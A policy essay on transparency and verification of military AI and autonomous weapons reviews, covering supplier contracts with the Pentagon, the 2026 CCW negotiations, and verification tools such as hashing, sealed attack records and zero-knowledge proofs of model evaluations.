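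OpenAI's terms are harder to assess because the company chose which clauses to publish. It says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The agreement does seem stronger on monitoring. OpenAI says its cloud deployment will let it "independently verify" that the military respects its limits, which Anthropic could not do. The public would still depend on OpenAI to report a breach, and classification might prevent its staff from doing so.

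OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons looks weaker than Anthropic's. It applies only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control, so if the policy stopped requiring it, the limit might disappear. OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, and would hold even if they changed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The wording gives their conclusion some support, because the sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control has no date. The question matters in practice because Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive in 2026.

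OpenAI also argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need the software on board and its agreement covers only the cloud. The restriction to the cloud is a real obstacle for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but less of an obstacle for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could receive its targets from a remote model.

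Few suppliers are likely to repeat this kind of disclosure. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the Washington ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Suppliers can see from the two judgments that Anthropic won its free speech argument in one court but still lost its place in the supply chain.

### Whether contracts can replace public rules

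Some of the Pentagon's defenders object to suppliers setting any limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes this case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether a company's terms of service allow the next step, and Amodei was not elected to make such decisions.

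That is a good argument for having legislators decide, but a weaker one for "any lawful use" terms, which are only as strict as the law behind them. No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can revise. The Pentagon can also waive the senior review that the directive requires. By contrast, neither side can normally rewrite a contract alone. A contract can also draw on the supplier's knowledge. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, which few legislators could match.

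It is less clear that such limits can be enforced. Both court cases were about how the government had punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions, and nobody asked either court to enforce them. The California court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic he had many to choose from. OpenAI points out that it could end its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but a supplier that tried might face the threats Anthropic faced, including an order to keep supplying the product. Even if the supplier succeeded, the Pentagon would only move the work to a company with fewer objections.

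Contracts seem a poor way to restrict a ministry's use of AI when the ministry does not want the restriction. They work much better for securing test access, documentation and notice of updates, because the ministry wants these and can withhold payment until the supplier provides them. Until legislators act, a contract may be the best available way to limit how a ministry uses AI, but those limits protect the public only while both parties want to keep them.

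Legislators could make these agreements more useful without writing detailed rules for each model. They could require the ministry to publish its standard clauses for AI, as the Pentagon in effect did with "any lawful use". They could also require it to tell the defence committees whenever it refuses a supplier's request for a limit on weapons or surveillance. The committees would then learn that a supplier considered its product unsafe for a particular use before the armed forces tried using it that way.

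## Exchange of information between states

A defence ministry can refuse to pay a supplier that withholds test data, but it cannot put similar pressure on another government. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, governments have only encouraged one another to exchange their practices on weapons reviews. The exchange is voluntary, so no government has to show another a legal opinion or a test result, and states may withhold anything related to national security or commercial secrets.

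### The wording from 2019 to 2025

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. In 2019 its expert group, the GGE, agreed on eleven guiding principles. Principle (e) repeats the duty in Article 36 almost word for word, but only for states that have such a duty, and does not mention sharing information. In its report that year, the group said that states were free to decide how to conduct their reviews, but that a voluntary exchange of best practices "could be beneficial", with allowance for national security and proprietary information.

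In its 2023 report the group focused more on how states should limit autonomous weapons, for example by restricting the types of target or the length of an operation. It left the exchange of practices voluntary.

In its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS called on states to conduct legal reviews and encouraged "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States", again with exceptions for national security and proprietary information. The wording had changed from "could be beneficial" six years earlier to "is encouraged".

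The state that owns the loitering munition could follow this advice by sending only two pages about its review committee to one ally. The clause sets no deadline or format, and nobody keeps a list of which states have shared what. A neighbouring state that received nothing could not claim that a promise had been broken. The exchange is also only "between States", so it would not directly help the member of parliament who asked about the munition.

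The word "practices" is broad enough for a government to describe a real case with the weapon's name removed, including what the lawyers found and what they made the engineers change, but the clause contains no request for such an account.

In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots asked for the requirements in this part of the draft to become part of a binding treaty. That could have made the reviews compulsory for every party, but it would have changed little about sharing, because the draft only encouraged a voluntary exchange of information.

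### The clause in the last week of talks

By September 2026 legal reviews had their own paragraph, then numbered 39, which included the sentence on exchange. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of 2 September, Pakistan called the wording "properly balanced" and opposed changing it in either direction. The United Arab Emirates also accepted the exchange but cared most about the exceptions, which it said kept it voluntary and protected sensitive technology.

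India proposed moving the sentence that encouraged sharing into a separate paragraph that would apply to all states. The rest of paragraph 39 applied to each state according to its own legal obligations, and India, like the United States and Turkey, is not a party to the treaty that contains Article 36. A government in that position could have read the encouragement as part of a duty it did not have.

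Britain made the strongest case for the exchange. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said in the afternoon session that the paragraph's "particular value" lay in the exchange of information, because sharing could build international confidence in the standards states apply. She was willing to see stricter wording on the duty to review as long as the group kept the sentence on exchange.

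The United States came closest to removing the sentence that encouraged sharing, perhaps without meaning to. To save time, it suggested replacing the disputed language on reviews with guiding principle (e), which does not mention sharing. Taken literally, this would have deleted the sentence, but the American objections were to other parts of the paragraph, such as the word "must" and the clause on modified weapons. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, the US delegate had only "very minor technical suggestions" on the part that had contained the sentence.

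The sentence therefore probably survived into the consensus report of 4 September, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, where the paragraph on reviews appears to be number 37. Russia had accepted the chair's wording of the main review clause, and Turkey's complaint was about language borrowed from Article 36. The transcripts can't confirm this, because the parties finished the text in a closed evening session. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UNODA (2026) now lists the final report beside the drafts of 7 July and 3 September, and anyone relying on the sentence should quote it from the final report. None of the proposals described here would have required a state to share anything.

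### Turkey's statement on source code and training data

Shortly before the adoption, Turkey set out its conditions for joining the consensus. Its delegate said that nobody should read the report "as requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Turkey asked for the statement to appear on the convention's website.

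The December draft had asked for none of these things, so the statement looks like a precaution against later, more demanding interpretations. Turkey has commercial reasons to take such a precaution, because its companies export armed drones. The statement did not mention error rates, legal opinions or conditions of use. But a manufacturer might still describe its trial results as proprietary, and the statement would then cover much of what a foreign reviewer wants to see.

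Turkey's statement shows what its government would probably resist in any later text, and under the consensus rule that resistance could be enough to block it. The statement does not change the report for other governments, and a country that buys a Turkish drone can still ask for trial data in the contract.

### Accidents, logs and sales

The December draft required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken international humanitarian law, but it did not require them to tell the other states affected. Under the draft, if a loitering munition crossed a border and hit a bus, the army that launched it would report the strike to its own superiors but would not have to inform the country where it happened.

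Some delegations objected even to this. Russia called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and wanted it deleted. Pakistan replied that "internal" was the key word, since each state could design its own mechanism. Peru would have accepted a broader version without that word, which might have allowed for reporting to others. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair then cut the paragraph to what he called its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

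A joint delegation from Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security had proposed adding a sentence to the same paragraph saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them reconstruct how a weapon had behaved. The request was modest, because the logs would stay with the state that made them. But a government that wants to reassure another state can only share logs it has kept, so the proposal would probably have done more for future openness than a more enthusiastic sentence about exchanging practices. The chair did not mention the proposal when he presented the shortened paragraph.

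On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph on sales from the group's text, saying that it might return in later negotiations. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. A seller bound by such a rule would need to know whether its product passed a review, and a careful buyer would have a reason to ask for the evidence. Turkey had objected that the paragraph affected defence planning, procurement and industrial policy, and India had not wanted to extend prohibitions from use to manufacture and transfer. Germany regretted the deletion and said it still considered the subject an integral part of the later negotiations.

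### Where governments stand

The table compares positions on legal reviews with positions on a treaty. It draws on the September transcripts and on Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

| Delegation | On legal reviews | On a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Preferred the 2019 principle; rejected the clause on modified weapons | Favours voluntary, non-binding norms |
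| Russia | Accepted the main clause; wanted the one on modified weapons deleted | Considers existing law sufficient |
| Turkey | Each state should review according to its own obligations | Does not want the group's work to lead to one |
| United Kingdom | Saw the exchange of practice as the most valuable part | Wanted a new mandate with broad support |
| Brazil | Considered the paragraph essential, especially for modified weapons | Wants a binding protocol |
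| ICRC | Wanted to keep the paragraph, with realistic testing | Wants binding rules |

A government's view of a treaty does not reliably predict its view of disclosure. Britain was not among the seven states that led the push for a binding protocol, yet it argued most strongly for states to exchange practice. Brazil and the ICRC want binding rules, but in the debate on this paragraph they defended the reviews and the clause on modifications without asking states to disclose what the reviews found.

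Delegates understandably did not demand test results, because they had only a few days to save language on human control and such a demand might have led to the loss of the whole paragraph. A treaty built on this text would therefore not, by itself, make weapons reviews much more open.

Russia's position leaves the least information to share. The United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records its delegate saying, at the preparatory meeting a week later, that each state should decide on the forms and methods of human control. Austria warned at the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Exchanging practices could not make states change their approaches, but it could reveal the differences between them, for example if one state's lawyers required an operator to confirm each target and another's did not.

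### The mandate from the November 2026 Review Conference

The report of 4 September went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November. Many governments wanted the conference to open treaty negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that considered the group's text a basis for negotiations, up from the 42 that had joined a statement to that effect a year earlier. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published during the conference, gave a higher figure. Jurist describes the same 98 more loosely, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

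The United States, Russia and other states blocked a negotiating mandate. The conference instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide after the drafting is finished whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

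An instrument's reporting provisions may matter more for openness about reviews than whether it is legally binding. A binding protocol that only encouraged voluntary exchange would produce little information, while a non-binding framework with a yearly questionnaire might produce more, at least from governments that answered it.

Amended Protocol II to the CCW, on mines and booby traps, already provides a model by requiring its parties to submit annual reports on matters such as their legislation and how they meet the protocol's technical requirements. In September the ICRC and Ireland both cited the protocol as proof that a CCW instrument can go beyond restating general law. They were thinking of its technical rules, but its reporting article is just as good a precedent. Under a similar article on autonomous weapons, each party could report, without revealing how a weapon works, whether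 it has a review procedure, which body conducts the reviews, and whether a software update leads to a new review.

### Procedures without results

The main criticism of this kind of sharing came in 2016 from Elizabeth Minor of the campaign group Article 36, who noted that states were asking each other about review procedures but not about results. Her description still fits the Geneva texts ten years later.

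Her criticism is strongest when one state is trying to judge another. The neighbour of the state with the loitering munition could receive an excellent description of that state's review procedure, and learn from it that the lawyers always ask what a weapon does when it loses its radio link. The neighbour still would not know that this munition keeps searching for targets for twenty minutes, or that the lawyers accepted this on condition that nobody launches it within thirty kilometres of the border. That condition would reassure the neighbour far more than the procedure would, but it appears only in the result of the review.

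Defenders of national reviews, such as Goussac and Liivoja, think it is enough for a state to explain its procedure and standards. Sharing procedures also helps ministries that are setting up their first review procedure, because they need a model to copy more than they need another state's verdict on a particular drone. Minor's criticism can obscure this benefit.

Review results are also hard to compare between states. States have joined different treaties, so lawyers in one country may have to reject a weapon that lawyers in another can approve. A list showing only which weapons passed or failed could make the stricter state's weapons look worse, which suggests publishing the legal basis with each result rather than withholding both.

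The defenders seem right that procedures are the best place to start, but Minor also seems right that procedures give other states little reason for confidence. A government could partly answer her criticism by describing, without naming the weapon, one review in which the lawyers demanded a change. That would at least show that the procedure can affect a purchase. A critic would reasonably point out that the government chose the case and ask how many other reviews led to no changes.

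### Expert meetings

Officials share more in small meetings than in formal negotiations such as those in Geneva, where diplomats speak on the record and have to defend a national position. At Australia's meetings on legal reviews, lawyers can ask each other how they write a test requirement or when they repeat a review after a software update. They can also admit that nobody in their government knows how to review a neural network.

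A drawback of these meetings is that the governments that send lawyers to them probably already take reviews seriously. The 2024 meeting in Sydney drew experts from only eight states, whereas the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties. Governments that conduct no reviews have little to contribute and may prefer not to reveal that they conduct none.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has used invented cases so that participants can discuss weapons without revealing secret ones. It ran four workshops, open to any delegate, during the GGE's session in August and September 2026. Each workshop posed legal questions about a fictional but realistic military operation. UNIDIR also presented a field manual of such scenarios in March.

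UNIDIR's scenarios are about using autonomous weapons in war, but the same method would suit weapons reviews. An organiser could give lawyers from five countries the same invented file on a munition that wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, and ask each team what conditions it would set for using it on a busy road. If one team allowed the munition to attack unaided and another required an operator to approve every target, they would discover a difference that descriptions of their review committees would not show. The exercise would still show only how the lawyers reason in a seminar. They might be more lenient at home, under pressure to approve a weapon the military is waiting for.

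### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Outside the CCW, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers military AI in general, including software that recommends targets as well as autonomous weapons. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not binding, but endorsing states undertake to use steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI lawful, and to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out its measures.

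The declaration's undertaking goes further on paper than the CCW clause because it covers every measure in the declaration, including testing and training, and does not limit the audience to other governments. However, each government decides what information is appropriate to release, and the declaration sets no form or timetable for publication. A ministry could therefore meet the commitment with a press release saying that it reviews its weapons.

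The Netherlands and South Korea initiated the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, which is useful because suppliers hold much of the evidence about military AI. Support has weakened with each round.

| Summit | Support for the final document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
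| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |

The A Coruña document encouraged states to share information on their national oversight arrangements where consistent with national security. This wording is close to the CCW's language on exchanging practices. Neither of the two leading military AI powers endorsed the document. The Netherlands also set up a Global Commission linked to the summits, which delivered its report in September 2025. The commission can advise governments but has no power to collect information from them.

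The CCW adopts texts by consensus, which weakens them but keeps the United States, China and Russia in the negotiations. REAIM can adopt a text without these states, but the text then does not commit the countries whose disclosures matter most.

### What happened to other voluntary exchanges

Governments have exchanged military information for decades. Participation in three schemes gives some idea of how many states would join an exchange on weapons reviews. The figures are approximate because some states report late.

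| Scheme | What states report | Is it compulsory? | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register of Conventional Arms, since 1992 | Imports and exports of major weapons | No | More than 120 states in its best year, around 2001; fewer than half as many in some later years |
| Biological Weapons Convention declarations, since 1987 | Laboratories, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and past programmes | Agreed by the parties, but not in the treaty | Fewer than half the parties for over thirty years; slightly more than half recently |
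| Arms Trade Treaty annual reports, for transfers since 2015 | Imports and exports of conventional weapons | Yes | More than 80% of the reports due for the first year; roughly two-thirds by the early 2020s |

Making reports compulsory seems to help less than one might expect. The Arms Trade Treaty requires reports but lets its parties leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, much as the CCW clause on reviews does. Even so, the parties have not submitted about a third of the reports due for recent years, and they share a growing proportion of the rest only with other governments.

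These schemes cover facts that most governments have or can find, such as how many tanks they imported. Only about twenty states are known to have a procedure for weapons reviews, so an exchange on the subject would start with far fewer potential contributors. If half of them took part, the exchange would produce about ten descriptions, and outsiders can already read that many. It would be worth having only if it drew in additional states or got more detail from those already known to have a procedure.

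The arms register also lets readers check one country's report against another's. If one country reports exporting twelve aircraft and the buyer reports importing eight, anyone can see the discrepancy. An exchange on legal reviews would lack this check, because when a government reports that its lawyers examined a loitering munition thoroughly, no other government has a matching record, except perhaps a foreign buyer that has done its own review.

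The biological declarations show how badly an unchecked exchange can mislead. The Soviet Union submitted them from the start, in 1987, while running a large and illegal biological weapons programme, and Russia admitted to a past offensive programme only in 1992. A weapons review is much less dramatic to hide, and most governments that describe their procedures are probably telling the truth. But a government that conducted no serious reviews could fill in the same form, and its answers might look better than those of an honest ministry that admitted it was short of experts.

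Regular reporting, unlike occasional speeches in Geneva, makes it possible to see which states have not answered. If the group drafting the new instrument included a short annual form and published the list of states that had returned it, a member of parliament could ask why her government was missing from the list. The form should let a state answer that it has no review procedure yet, because the many governments in that position would otherwise have an obvious reason not to reply.

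## Ways an outsider could check a state's claims

An annual form would not let other states check whether a government follows the review procedure it describes. SIPRI (2015) describes Article 36 reviews as "national procedures beyond any kind of international oversight".

Researchers have suggested several ways to check such claims. In some, outsiders would read files or watch trials. Others would use cryptography to prevent a state from rewriting its records after something went wrong. Most have not been put into practice, and several come from work on banning autonomous weapons or regulating commercial AI, so those would need adapting to fit a weapons review.

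### Peer review of national procedures

In a peer review, officials from one or two other governments would visit the defence ministry, read the order that set up its legal reviews, and question its lawyers and engineers. They might also read one finished legal opinion with the weapon's name removed. They would then report whether the procedure works as the ministry describes.

The visitors would need a standard to compare the procedure with, and a draft exists. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe its origins in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). Researchers read all the written submissions states made to the GGE between 2013 and 2023 and found six recurring themes on legal reviews, including transparency and the independence of the reviewers. Experts who met in Sydney in 2023 developed this material into 30 "elements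 of possible good practice". Sanders and Cavdarski also raise the idea of a permanent mechanism for exchanging information, but they do not propose that governments examine one another.

Under the UN Convention against Corruption, two other parties, chosen by lot, assess each party's laws and practice, and the UN publishes at least a summary of their findings. The nearest equivalent for weapons reviews seems to be Australia's expert meetings, but there participants describe their own procedures to colleagues, which is less demanding than letting colleagues assess them. UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024) announced a portal for information on legal reviews, which the office expected to open in 2025. A portal could give visiting officials something to read before they arrived, but it would not check what governments posted there.

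A peer review could establish that a state has a procedure, that qualified people run it and that they have used it. The state would reveal very little, because the visiting reviewers would not need sensor data. The peer review could not show whether a particular munition works.

Getting states to participate in peer review is the harder problem. *Weapons* lists the states at the 2024 meeting as Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. These states are unlikely to fight one another, so a peer review among them would reassure few of the people who are worried. At the UNODA event, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC called for financial support for countries that lack the means to conduct reviews. Offering that support together with a peer review might attract governments that would otherwise stay away.

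### Joint reviews by states buying the same system

Suppose three governments order the same loitering munition. Each party to Additional Protocol I must reach its own legal conclusion, but the three can run the trials together and read one another's opinions. If a claim about the failure rate needs 3,000 trials, each government could pay for 1,000.

A joint review would expose little that the three buyers would not learn anyway, because all of them will own the munition. It would also let each ministry's work be checked by others that have their own soldiers and civilians to protect. If the first country's lawyers approved the munition for use in towns and the second country's lawyers refused, both would want to know why. The Netherlands already takes a step in this direction by relying on another government's assessment if that government will substantiate it.

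Three states that share trials of a weapon they are all buying may still judge it too leniently, because they all want it and may have promised their armies a delivery date. They may also have joined different treaties or receive different versions of the software, and the trials would support claims only about the version tested. The manufacturer's contract would have to let the buyers share data, and outsiders would learn nothing unless the buyers published a joint summary. A summary signed by all three governments would be harder to dismiss than a statement from one minister, particularly if it recorded where their lawyers had disagreed.

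### An expert panel or trusted third party

A permanent international body could look into particular weapons and incidents. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed one in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, as part of a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. It would employ technical experts, run the treaty's safeguards and investigate suspected breaches when it had a mandate. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) uses the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban as a model, and thinks such a body would suit a worldwide treaty better than having states inspect each other.

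For weapons reviews, a much smaller panel might be enough. A few experts whom both sides accept could read the loitering munition's file inside the ministry and answer questions agreed in advance, such as whether the lawyers had trial results for the software now in service and whether the munition met the error rate they had set. Only the answers would leave the building. The panel would need the right to ask for the original trial reports, because the ministry could otherwise prepare a file just for the visit.

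*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more intrusive approach, in which inspectors monitor military production sites to check that nobody is developing especially powerful new weapons. It rates this approach as highly feasible within two to four years, but lists lack of political will and loss of privacy as large barriers. It adds that inspectors may struggle to look for weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

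Political will is a serious obstacle for any panel, given Marijan's doubts about outside audits. States may not use inspections even where they have agreed to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has taken place. Demanding one amounts to a public accusation, which probably deters governments that only suspect a violation.

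An unofficial monitor can work without any state's permission. Gubrud and Altmann regard the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which is run by non-governmental organisations, as the de facto verification mechanism for the bans on those weapons. A similar group for military AI could compare published reviews with tenders, test reports and photographs of wreckage. It would find contradictions between public documents but could not inspect the software.

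### Observed tests

European armies have long let foreign officers watch their exercises. States have also exchanged photographs of their major weapons, and details such as the calibre of a tank's main gun, under the Vienna Document of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and formerly under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Altmann wants similar exchanges for remotely controlled weapons, and wants states to be required to accept observers at exercises and inspectors at bases.

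An outside observer can measure a gun's calibre, but may not be able to tell from watching a loitering munition dive on a decoy whether the munition or an operator chose the target. Observers would also need to see many launches to judge how often the munition makes mistakes. If they saw twenty launches without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The host's choice of scene could also mislead observers, since an army can stage a trial in good weather with decoys its software has seen many times. A trial would be fairer if the host had to freeze the software before the observers chose the decoys and positions, because the host could then no longer tune the software to the test. But the host would be showing foreign officers how the munition performs against targets they had picked, and an officer from a rival army would naturally pick the disguises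 their own army planned to use.

Observed tests seem best suited to allies and prospective buyers. Between rivals, it might be wiser to demonstrate a safety function, such as a munition's ability to turn away when its operator calls off the attack. The rival would learn what it most wants to know without seeing what the target-recognition system mistakes for a tank.

### Tiered disclosure

Tiered disclosure would give different audiences different amounts of detail. The public might learn a munition's software version and the date of its legal review, a parliamentary committee might also see the error rates and conditions of use, and a government buying the munition might receive the trial reports.

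Marijan's *Through a Glass, Darkly* proposes layers of commitments, some inside the defence ministry and others international. Inside the ministry, she wants developers to document their data and testers to set stricter standards when civilian software moves into military use. Forces should have a system recertified if they take it to an environment where it hasn't been tested, and teams should monitor it after fielding. Internationally, she wants binding rules, supported by voluntary measures and exchanges of information. She does not expect full transparency from this, but hopes for "a satisfactory level of translucency" in the uses that matter most for global security.

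Her framework would create many of the records an outsider might want, such as a certificate showing that the army had retested a desert munition before sending it to a city. But it would not give outsiders a right to see them, and Marijan expects states to keep certification details to themselves. The US-led Political Declaration has the same gap. One of its measures is for states to make the methods, data and documentation behind military AI transparent to "their relevant defense personnel", who all work for the government concerned.

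Tiered disclosure protects secrets well, but it allows checking only if someone who has read the fuller version can vouch for the shorter one. A state auditor with access to the trial reports could certify that the public summary matched them. Without such certification, the public would have to rely on the ministry's word and might not notice if the ministry moved an embarrassing result to a more restricted tier.

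### Lodging a digital fingerprint

Cryptography offers an inexpensive way to stop a ministry from secretly rewriting its records. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, often 64 characters long, that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

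Gubrud and Altmann proposed using hashes to protect records of attacks, and Altmann suggests that, until there is a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the codes as a confidence-building measure. A ministry could treat its review of the loitering munition in the same way:

1. When the lawyers finish the review, the ministry computes a hash of the munition's software and one of each document in the file, including the legal opinion and the trial reports.
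2. It sends the hashes to the intermediary, which records the date. The software and documents stay in the ministry.
3. Two years later, the munition hits a bus and an inquiry begins. The ministry gives the investigators the legal opinion.
4. The investigators compute the opinion's hash and compare it with the one that the intermediary holds. If the two match, nobody has changed the opinion since the ministry lodged it.

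Hashing each document separately would let the ministry reveal the opinion while keeping the sensor specifications secret. The ministry should also add a long random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival who suspected that a one-line document read "approved for open country only" could hash that sentence and check for a match.

The method would stop the ministry from inventing a thorough review after an accident, or secretly deleting a warning its lawyers had given. It would reveal almost nothing, because the intermediary holds only codes. The necessary software is free and widely used.

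A matching hash does not show that the file's contents are true, because the testers could have made up their results before the file was hashed. It also does not show that the munition that hit the bus was running the lodged software, because the army might have installed an update the night before. Investigators could hash the software in a surviving munition from the same batch, but they would have to trust the device that read it and trust that nobody had reinstalled the lodged version first.

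A dishonest ministry could also lodge two opinions, one cautious and one permissive, and later reveal whichever suited it. The intermediary could prevent this by accepting only one file for each software version and publishing how many it held. If the ministry refused to open the file, investigators would at least know that it existed and when the ministry had lodged it.

### Sealed records of attacks

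Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would check each attack afterwards to show that a person had controlled it. They consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and they expect armed forces to reject such an inspection as far too intrusive.

Suppose an operator controls an armed drone from a console. The console would record the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", so called because anyone could examine its hardware and software, would compute a hash of the record and store it with the time of the command. It would also send the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which would separately record when the drone fired.

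International inspectors would periodically collect the codes. If they later suspected that a drone had attacked on its own, they could ask the state for the full record and check it against the code. They would also check that the command came before the shot and that the console's code appeared in the drone's box, which would show that the two had been in contact. An attack with no matching command would be evidence that the drone had acted alone.

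In Altmann's later version, the state would hand over records only when they no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps after several months and probably not much more than a year. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those in which a drone reacted faster than a person could, or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it would send its data to the control station just beforehand.

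Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. The scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, by Gubrud and Altmann, proposes adding routine inspections of the sites where states develop, test and store such weapons, while national intelligence services watch for any large secret programme.

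The scheme would be valuable even without a ban, because its records would show how long the operator looked at the target before approving the attack. If a review had required operators to identify each vehicle independently, and the records showed approvals after two seconds, investigators would have good reason to think the army was ignoring the condition. Of the designs discussed here, this one most directly tests whether forces follow a review's conditions in combat.

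The record would not show that the operator understood the picture or that the attack was lawful. It covers only weapons that the state has registered, so a state could keep a few unregistered ones for attacks it did not want to explain. It is also less useful for weapons that may lawfully attack without approval, because a missing command would not be evidence of anything improper. For those weapons, the record would instead have to show who launched the weapon, where, and with what limits.

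### Proving a test result without revealing the software

Hashes can show that software has not changed, but not how well it works. Zero-knowledge proofs could help show performance. These are cryptographic methods that let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The ministry could use one to prove that its recogniser had achieved a certain error rate while keeping the recogniser secret.

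South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a working version for commercial AI in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer translates the model into a fixed series of arithmetic operations and publishes a hash of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The developer then runs the model on test data and, for each answer, produces a proof that the model with that hash gave it. A further proof can combine the answers into a single score while keeping the individual answers private. A user who later doubts that an answer came from the same model can challenge the developer to prove that it did.

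*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that the developer lock the model before the auditor chooses the test data, so the developer cannot train the model to pass that particular test. For the loitering munition, the ministry would lock the recogniser, an auditor would pick 3,000 images of vehicles, and the ministry would prove how many civilian vehicles the locked version had flagged as military.

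These proofs used to be very slow to produce. South and colleagues needed about 3 seconds per image for a simple image classifier with some 20,000 parameters, but 46 minutes for a single output from a language model with 250,000. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters, and an auditor can check the proof in under half a second. Their timing covers the model's main operations rather than a complete proof, but it is still a large improvement. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that produces these proofs for a version of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Most target recognisers are far smaller, so computing time may soon stop being the main obstacle.

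In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI in use. The technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial production, but none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI itself. Defence ministries are therefore the kind of user that Ansari found hardest to control, although the review covers commercial services.

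Some of the difficulties are specific to weapons. The auditor would need images that look like those from the munition's own camera, and the ministry may consider that camera secret. The methods hide a model's weights but generally reveal its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. Liang and colleagues prove results for a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original. South and colleagues note that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and a test on stored images does not show how the weapon would perform with vibration, dirt on the lens or a jammed radio link.

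The later challenge could still help establish whether the munition that hit the bus was running the locked software, which a hash leaves open. Investigators could take the last image from the munition's sealed record and ask the ministry to prove how the locked software classifies it. If the locked software identified a bus and rejected it as a target, the munition was probably running different software. This test would depend on the sealed record, because it would work only if the image was genuine.

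### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Rival states have allowed checks on their nuclear weapons, which counts against the view that rivals will never allow checks on their weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how those checks worked. Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and international inspectors measure it and keep the sites under surveillance. Under some of their arms limitation treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, declared the number, type and location of their weapons and checked each other's figures through satellites and visits. To detect nuclear tests, a network of 300 stations monitors for explosions and samples the air.

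Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, although states did attempt a few serious violations. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the shock led governments to strengthen the inspections considerably.

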